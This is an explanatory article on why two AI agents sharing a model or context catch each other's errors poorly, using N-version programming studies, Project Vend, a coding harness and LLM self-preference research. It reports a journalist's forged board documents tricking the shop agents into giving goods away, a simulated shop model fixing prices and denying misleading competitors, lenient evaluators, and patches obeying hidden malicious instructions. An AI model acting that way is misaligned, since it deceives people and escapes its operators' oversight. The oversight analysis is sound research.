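If two separately written programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability (E[θ])². In this model, the probability is (E[θ])² plus the variance of the difficulty. Variance is never negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 2% for each agent, and half are hard, with an error rate of 38%. Each agent is then wrong on 20% of tasks overall. Both are wrong on 0.04% of the easy tasks and 14.44% of the hard ones. This averages 7.24%, compared with the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all tasks. The correlation is about 0.2, even though the agents don't communicate or share code. If one agent has erred, there is a 95% chance that the task is hard, and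 the chance that the other agent has also erred rises from 20% to 36%.

The same example shows why Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe such a system. If the company sends the agents only hard tasks, their errors become uncorrelated, because difficulty no longer varies. Yet the two agents now fail together on 14.44% of tasks, twice as many as before. The correlation depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agents, so a developer can't assume that a correlation measured on a benchmark will hold for a different workload.

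Assuming independence underestimates joint errors by the largest factor when errors are rare. With an error rate p of 20% and a correlation ρ of 0.2, joint errors are 1.8 times as common as they would be under independence. With an error rate of 0.1% and the same correlation, they are about 200 times as common, because the joint error rate under independence, p², shrinks much faster than the amount correlation adds, ρp(1 − p). In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. No program fails on almost 99% of the inputs, and at most a tenth of programs fail on any of the rest. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

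Extra votes can make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers would get a particular input wrong, a majority vote of three fails on it 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five fails 68.3% of the time. A system that uses a third agent to settle disputes runs this risk on any task that most agents get wrong.

### A second agent with different strengths

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same tasks are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let programs come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty for each input. For methods A and B, the chance that both programs fail is

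P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative when the agents have opposite strengths. In the same example, if the second agent has an error rate of 38% on the tasks the first finds easy and 2% on the ones it finds hard, each agent is still wrong on 20% of all tasks. But the chance that both are wrong on any given task is now 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent and 7.24% if they had the same strengths.

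Developers should not count on a negative covariance between the two agents' error rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the evidence and saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found one in experimental data, but the experiment was rather contrived and used planted errors. A partial difference between the agents is more realistic and still helps. If the second agent's error rates are 11% on the easy tasks and 29% on the hard ones, both agents err on 5.6% of tasks.

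A more different second agent can also be so much less accurate that the pair does worse. Suppose it errs on 40% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Its errors are then completely independent of the executor's, yet both agents are wrong on 8% of tasks, slightly more than with two agents of the original kind. It would also disagree with 40% of the executor's right answers, compared with 16% for the original pair. Littlewood and colleagues similarly note that a very different development method may produce programs so much less reliable that a pair using both methods is worse than two programs made by the better method.

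### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

These models explain why errors might overlap, but not how much they overlap. The best-known measurement is in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Engineers were already relying on pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In Gothenburg, a railway system turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Some researchers had also proposed testing two programs by comparing their outputs with each other, without working out the right outputs, on the assumption that programs that agree are correct. At least two earlier experiments had relied on that assumption, so they could have missed any error that both programs shared.

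Knight and Leveson asked 27 students in advanced classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They could consult any reference book, as engineers at two separate companies might. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it was included in the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

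The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 values for every input, and any difference from the output of a heavily tested reference program counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given how often each one failed on its own, independence would have produced about 126. The statistical test compares the observed number K with the number expected from n inputs when the chance of a multiple failure is P:

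z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared classroom does not explain the overlap. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one input. This is the most extreme case in the data, but Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities.

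They found 45 faults, of which about half involved more than one program. Two of them show how people who work apart can go wrong in the same place:

- Some programmers had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line and did it by measuring the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer tested for only one of these. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231.
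- Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the computer. Each program failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but on only eight inputs did the mistake make more than one of them fail.

The cosine fault shows why reading the work is a poor way to judge independence. Four people made the same mistake, but their programs rarely failed together. Conversely, some programs failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. How well two agents can check each other depends on whether they fail on the same tasks, not on how similar their reasoning looks.

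Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the overlap. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult. Ordinary testing may also remove the mistakes that only one person makes and leave the shared ones. If that is right, agents' errors could become more correlated as a system improves, because each round of testing and repair would mostly remove errors that a second agent would have caught.

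### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and his former students, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Most of the criticism was about method. Avizienis called the programming process "casual" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in the Los Angeles experiments for which failure rates were published. The critics also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson answered that it was short because it left out all guidance on algorithms, while the 64-page specification in the latest Los Angeles study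 prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which pushed the programmers towards the same design.

Avizienis and his colleagues also claimed different results. However, they had counted identical faults in the code, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence in the published papers that they had tested whether failures were independent. A later NASA project ran that test on 20 programs and also rejected independence. It used a development method close to the Los Angeles one, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics was on the team. On the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had a much stronger case. They did not claim that their result holds for every application, and all the experiments on both sides used students and small programs.

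Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote delivers a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson had counted any input on which a majority of programs failed, even if their outputs differed. They answered that a system which delivers nothing has also failed. That is reasonable for an aircraft that has to keep flying, but Joseph's objection has more force for a pair of agents that reports revenue. They can stop and ask the user when their answers differ, so two different wrong answers do much less harm than two identical ones. For such a system, the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on the errors that comparing all the programs' outputs would have missed.

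The experiment also gives some support to using more than one program. In the reply, the average failure rate is 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote, which is about 17 times lower. The counts for the 27 programs imply that, if failures had been independent, the groups of three would have failed on about one input in a million instead of 40. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate was 0.006 for single programs and 0.0002 for groups of three. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also found that multiple versions did better than single ones on average in every controlled experiment they knew of.

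N-version programming was too expensive for most developers, since N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write the extra versions cheaply.

### Where a planner and an executor differ from two programs

The comparison with N-version programming fits best when the planner and the executor each answer the user's request from scratch, without the other's answer in its context. They then do the same job on the same inputs, and difficulty varies between requests as Eckhardt and Lee describe. A request for total revenue is easy for both agents, and a request that leaves "active" undefined is hard for both. If the agents also share a model, they may have much more in common than task difficulty.

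The fit is worse when the executor works from the planner's plan. Both theoretical models assume that the two programs are independent on any given input, and Knight and Leveson tried to ensure this by keeping the programmers apart. An executor reads the plan, so it can inherit an error it would not have made alone. If both agents compute their answers by following the planner's plan exactly, the correlation is 1, their wrong answers always coincide, and comparing the answers catches none of the errors.

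When the planner inspects the executor's output, the executor fails by producing a wrong output and the planner fails by not noticing it. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, studied software with this structure, where a primary part does the computation and a secondary part checks it for errors. They point out that this design is more popular and much less controversial than N-version programming, but has the same difficulties in somewhat subtler forms.

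Littlewood and Miller's formula shows how this could happen if θ_B is taken as the chance that the checker misses an error on a given task. Suppose easy and hard tasks are equally common, the executor errs on 2% of easy tasks and 38% of hard ones, and the checker misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. A developer who plants equal numbers of errors in both kinds of task will measure a catch rate of 70%. But 95% of the executor's real errors are on hard tasks, so the catch rate in use is 52%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, 11.8% of passed outputs are wrong, rather than the 7.7% expected from the measured catch rate. This can happen even if the agents share no model or misconception, as long as errors are harder to notice on the tasks where they are more common.

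Acceptance criteria resemble the test in a recovery block, an older design in which one program runs, a test decides whether to accept its output, and a second program takes over if the output fails. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment with professional programmers in which such a system masked about 70% of the failures that the main program would have had alone. But whoever writes the test may overlook the same things as the programmer. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson mention a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They thought this made sense because the people who construct test data are likely to make the same mistakes that many programmers make. Similarly, a planner that writes both the plan and its acceptance criteria may repeat its mistakes in the criteria.

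The difficulty of a single input is easier to estimate for agents than it was for the programs of the 1980s. Eckhardt and Lee would have needed many separately written programs, which almost nobody could afford, because rerunning one program would normally have produced the same failure. An agent's output can vary from run to run, and each run costs little. A developer can give a planner and an executor the same 100 tasks with known answers, run each agent 20 times on every task, and check whether their error rates rise on the same tasks. If the planner instead inspects the executor's work, the developer would record how often the planner notices the executor's actual errors on each task.

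## What happens when both agents run on the same model

A planner and an executor that run on the same model share everything the model learned in training, including its mistakes. Even with separate instructions and contexts, one agent may make an error that the other overlooks for the same reason.

### Five routes to a shared failure

In the example with 600,000 euros of revenue, suppose the user asks for revenue per customer and means the 3,000 people who bought something during the quarter. The right answer is still 200 euros. But the database's `customers` table has 5,000 rows, one for each registered account. The planner writes "count the customers", the executor counts the rows, and the result is 120 euros. When the planner inspects the query, it sees a count of the `customers` table and accepts it. If the planner works out its own answer instead, it may well count the same rows.

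The two agents won't always agree. If the model wrongly counts registered accounts in nine runs out of ten, two separate runs will agree on 120 81% of the time. Comparing the answers would catch only one in ten of the executor's errors.

The agents can arrive at the same wrong answer by at least five routes, and some of them don't require a shared model:

| Route | How both agents come to accept 120 | Can it affect two different models? |
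|---|---|---|
| The same gap in knowledge | Neither agent knows that the user counts only buyers | Yes, if both models have the gap |
| The same trained disposition | Both agents tend to answer at once, so neither asks what "customer" means | Yes, if their training was similar |
| Self-preference | The planner rates the query too highly because it resembles its own work | Less often, though related models may write alike |
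| The same misleading context | Both agents read an old data guide that defines a customer as a registered account | Yes |
| Mutual reinforcement in conversation | The executor defends its count, the planner agrees, and both become more confident | Yes |

A developer can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the planner flags 120 once the definition is in its context, it lacked the knowledge. If it has the definition and still accepts 120, a trained disposition or self-preference is more likely. Removing the data guide shows whether it misled both agents. Saving the agents' answers before they exchange messages shows whether the conversation changed those answers.

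Two agents can also run on related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model verifying its own solutions, those of a related model (as when a large Llama 3 model checks a small one), and those of an unrelated model.

### Project Vend: a manager and a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes such a pair running a real business. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop alone in Anthropic's San Francisco office, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. They also gave it a manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model.

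Like a planner, Seymour set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius reported back to it in a Slack channel. In one message, Seymour required its own approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a margin below 50%. The message also gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80, which a simple program would have calculated correctly.

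Anthropic wanted the manager, Seymour, to stop Claudius from giving away money, as it had in the first phase. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled, and both of these gave up all the revenue. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic doesn't say how much each kind of concession cost, so the counts don't show whether the total cost fell.

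Neither agent questioned a contract that turned out to be illegal. A product engineer asked Claudius about buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour praised the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen or collect it if the price had fallen. The United States has banned onion futures since 1958. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another staff member told them about the law. Seymour then cancelled the plan.

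Both agents may have known the relevant law and failed to use it, although this looks like a shared gap in knowledge. The Onion Futures Act is a well-known oddity, and the model might have named it if someone had asked whether the contract was legal. Perhaps both agents were too eager to help. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems, and that the agents made decisions more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a business.

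Staff also sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Seymour and Claudius had been chatting all night. One exchange lasted nearly 13 hours and ended in messages about "eternal transcendence", in which the agents praised each other in increasingly grand terms. Seymour claimed a business pipeline across four continents, but the shops have only operated on two. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer instructions.

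Anthropic concludes that Seymour, the manager agent, shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, and that this makes sense because both ran on the same model. It adds that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour. The shared model is a plausible explanation for the shared weaknesses, but the project can't confirm it without a controlled comparison. Anthropic reports no trial with a manager on a different model. It also changed the models, instructions and tools during the same period, while staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. A manager on a different model with similar training might have approved the same refunds.

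Anthropic had more success with procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before making an offer. Its inventory records also always included the purchase price of each item. Prices and waiting times increased, but both became more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, also did better than the manager. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

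### The Wall Street Journal's trial

Anthropic also let journalists at the Wall Street Journal run the shop for about three weeks from mid-November 2025. According to the newspaper's report, which To Vima republished, Claudius worked alone on Sonnet 3.7 in the first week, and nearly 70 journalists could message it. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and its losses passed $1,000.

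The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour as manager. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story sent Claudius forged documents. One stated that the business existed to bring fun to the newspaper's staff. Another stated that the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which resisted at first but accepted the supposed decision after discussing it with Claudius, and everything became free again.

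Seymour was there to stop Claudius from being talked into things, but Seymour's information about the board came through Claudius. The forgery therefore misled both agents, and the conversation removed any doubt Seymour had left. A manager on another model could have fallen for the same papers. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested instead that Claudius lost track of its goals because so many instructions and messages had built up in its context. They also noted that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the public one, but nobody tested either explanation.

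Andon Labs has since tested newer models in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, without a manager over the shopkeeper. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs. In a version with competing shops, it organised a price-fixing agreement and later denied having sent competitors to expensive suppliers. A stronger model can evidently run a simulated shop at a profit without a manager. These tests don't show whether a manager on the same model would have objected to the price-fixing, which served the goal of making money.

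### A coding system built on one model

In March 2026, Anthropic described a coding system that got much better results from agents running on a single model. The system has a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that tests it. The first version used Claude Opus 4.5.

The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Its instructions tell it to focus on what the product should do, because a wrong technical detail in the plan could cause errors throughout the code. The generator then builds one feature at a time. Before each round, it proposes what to build and how to verify the result. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a contract. They communicate by writing files for each other.

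After the generator finishes a feature, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and tests the database behind it. It grades the work on product depth, function, visual design and code quality. If any score is below its threshold, the generator has to fix the problems.

An Anthropic engineer compared this system with a single agent by asking each for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't work because the characters on screen didn't respond to the controls. The three agents' program made playable games but cost more than 20 times as much to produce. Their planner had turned the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten rounds, and the contract for the third round alone contained 27 criteria.

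The evaluator was lenient at first, even though it was a separate agent. In early runs it found real problems, then concluded they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grades were reasonable. Anthropic believes that an evaluator on the same model still tends to be generous, but that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

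The improved evaluator missed some faults. One level had a wall too high to jump over, and nothing in the program explained that users should create characters before building a level. The single agent's program was confusing in the same way. Anthropic attributes this to the model's weak sense of how people use products, which the generator and evaluator would share.

The newer Claude Opus 4.6 needed less checking, so the engineer dropped the separate rounds and moved the evaluation to the end of the run. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense for many tasks that the model could now do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder work. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in its next round of feedback, that the record button didn't capture any sound. It was less help with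 how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

This evidence consists of a few demonstrations that one engineer judged mostly by using the results. The single agent had no planner and a much smaller budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

### Why the two projects may have turned out differently

The most likely explanation is that the evaluator had evidence from outside the model. A broken button does nothing regardless of what the model expects, and noticing this takes less skill than writing its code. Seymour, by contrast, relied largely on Claudius's reports and its own judgement of what was reasonable. Both projects support this explanation. The evaluator was weakest where it couldn't test the result, such as how the music sounded, and Claudius improved when it had to look up prices and delivery times.

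The coding agents also had more specific criteria. They agreed on dozens of tests, while Seymour had broad targets and a rule about margins. A refund gives money away without changing any price, so a shopkeeper could follow the rule and still lose the revenue. Anthropic's instructions to Seymour may have covered refunds, but Seymour's decisions suggest they weren't firm enough.

The agents' dispositions mattered in both projects. The evaluator's early approvals look much like Seymour's, so leniency wasn't limited to the shop. The engineer corrected the evaluator's leniency by comparing its verdicts with the application and changing its instructions. Anthropic also improved the shop's agents with better instructions, but unlike the evaluator, those agents faced customers who were trying to trick them.

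The way the agents communicated may also have contributed. Seymour and Claudius had an open-ended chat, while the coding agents exchanged files about a defined piece of work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions a small earlier trial in which a worker, a verifier and a director ran on one model. The later agents could read the earlier ones' conclusions and merely confirmed them. This is weak evidence, because the trial was a pilot from the author's own unreviewed work. The coding agents could also read each other's files, so access to another agent's views can't be the whole explanation.

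Neither project varied these factors one at a time. Controlled experiments have separated some of them, mostly on tasks simpler than running a shop or building an application.

### Do models favour their own work?

Early experiments suggested that models favour their own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. All three disproportionately favoured their own summaries, even though the prompt didn't identify who had written them.

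GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy at this to more than 90%, and models that became better at recognising their own work also preferred it more strongly. That fits the idea that models favour a text because they recognise it, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove this.

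The judgements also depended on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped it, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, so they averaged the results from both orders. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises experiments of this kind for using the same group of models as both judges and writers. Each judge then compares its own output with that of a different set of models, which makes it harder to find the cause of a preference.

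A more basic problem is that a model may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They started with questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and measured the probability that the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. Self-preference is the difference:

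self-preference = average of [P(chooses its own inferior answer) − P(chooses another model's inferior answer)]

If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 51% of the time, self-preference accounts for only 3 points. The other 51 points come from poor judgement unrelated to who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference those studies had measured remained. In their rerun of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, by 17.8 points on one collection and 22.8 on the other. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these two results depend on its judgement.

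The bias didn't disappear everywhere. The table gives the results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Part due to self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
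| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The larger models had more self-preference, but they also made fewer errors, so the last row is based on only 50 wrong answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before choosing didn't reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes increased it in the Qwen models. All of these models are now old, and it is unclear whether self-preference still increases with size in current ones.

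These findings shouldn't reassure a developer whose planner and executor share a model. When a Qwen2.5 model had got a question wrong, it did no better than chance at choosing between its wrong answer and a right one. An executor on the same model will tend to fail on the same questions, so the planner's check is weak where the executor is likely to be wrong, even if the planner has no preference for its own work. Most of this weakness comes from the shared gap in knowledge. The experiment kept the judge the same and changed the author of the answers, so it doesn't show how much a checker on a different model would help.

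A developer can test a particular system for self-preference with the design in *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studied questions about medical images. Every model grades wrong answers from every model, including its own, without knowing which model wrote them. The developer then checks whether models accept their own errors more often, after adjusting for how lenient each grader is and how convincing each model's errors are.

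### The same work in a different conversation

A model's verdict can also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes a user presented the work in a fresh context. Other times the model rated the work in the same response that had produced it, or in reply to a follow-up question. The models tended to rate the same work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output.

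The bias was stronger for bad work, which made the ratings less useful for telling good patches from bad ones. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response as the patch. In another test, some patches contained security flaws because the model had obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the code it was repairing. The model was up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as the model's own output.

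Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on how the model rated it. The average rating usually moved by no more than half a point out of ten when the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The rating depended instead on whether the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had already done.

The bias was also much weaker when another model had written the code. In the same conversational setups, AUROC for another model's patches stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a planner only on a fixed set of another model's mistakes could therefore miss the problem. But the experiments used short, simple exchanges, so it isn't clear how large the bias would be in a long agent session.

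A planner and an executor with separate contexts avoid most of this bias, because the executor's output reaches the planner as new material. If both roles share one conversation, the planner reviews the output as part of its own earlier work. Some developers build systems this way because it is simple and saves computation.

### Errors a model fixes only in someone else's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error more readily when it appears to come from someone else. The experiment put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the second case, for example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and the reply begins with "The answer is 3." A model that corrects the user's 3 but not its own can produce the right answer, so a gap in knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

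Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right final answer | error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its recovery rate drops when errors are in its own replies instead of users' messages. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot over 14 openly available models was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

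Training data seems to be part of the cause. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", were almost absent from most of the datasets for ordinary chat models that Tsui examined. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced it by 76.0%.

In Tsui's experiment, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had little or no blind spot. Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning models still rated their own work too favourably, but those models had already finished the work, whereas Tsui's could correct themselves as they continued an answer. A model may be good at correcting itself while it writes and still overrate the finished work.

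The 64.5% also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When models were shown their own errors as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. They may have been unable to recognise many of the rest. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly solve the problem, because one agent's answer reaches the next as outside text. A planner and an executor on the same model get this benefit if their contexts are separate, but judging by these figures, it could be small.

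A planner may catch more errors when it is explicitly told to look for them. The models in Tsui's example received a wrong answer with no request to check it, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating and found that models in a fresh context separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly. The two results also come from different models and tasks, so a developer can't use either to predict what share of errors a planner will catch.

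Song's main experiment found less benefit from a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them, either in the session that had produced them or in a new one. Reviews in the original session had an F1 score of 27.1% and those in a new session 28.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found the strongest bias when models judged their own mistakes, because the errors in Song's experiment were planted.

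Song also measured how often different reviews found the same errors. When the same model did two separate reviews, both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. For reviews by two different models, the figure was between 37 and 46%. Reviewers on the same model overlapped more, but each still found errors that the other missed. Song wrote the paper alone, it hasn't been peer reviewed, and some of the same-model records are transcriptions without the original output, so the exact figures are uncertain. The 52.2% also leaves out any error that both reviews missed, such as one hidden by a gap in the model's knowledge.

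## What makes the second agent a better check

A developer can make the second agent differ from the first in its model, its context, its evidence, and whether it attempts the task before judging. Each difference can remove some shared failures but leaves others:

| What differs | Shared failure it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A gap in knowledge or a trained disposition that only the executor's model has | Mistakes that both models have learned |
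| The context | Acceptance of an output because the executor's reasoning came first | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| A separate attempt first | Acceptance of an answer because it looks plausible | Mistakes that the checker makes too |
| The evidence | A belief that the data contradict | Errors in the source or the test |

### A different model

A checker on another model helps most if the two models fail differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models to find out how different they are. For each pair of models on two public leaderboards, they took the multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

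| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. After allowing for these factors, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13 to 14 points more often on Helm in the regression. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

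These percentages measure how often wrong answers match, not how often two models get the same questions wrong. A developer who compares separate answers needs both numbers.

Kim and colleagues also used each company's most accurate model as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. To see how a weaker model gets overrated, suppose an executor gets 80 of 100 answers right and a stronger planner agrees with 78 of those. If the planner also shares 5 of the executor's 20 wrong answers, it agrees with 83 answers and overstates the executor's accuracy by 3 points. Many systems pair a strong planner with a cheaper executor in this way.

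A judge can favour a similar model even if it comes from another company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but the calculation is simpler if each model gives only one answer. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%, of them. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

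Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The judges may have preferred a familiar style, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge will also accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

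Both studies found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Both kinds judged 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion, which people had also judged.

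The very different design still led to similar errors. On the most confident errors of Jev, the first decision model, three recent language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%. Some of these verdicts may not be wrong. Among cases that several people had judged, the human judges had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

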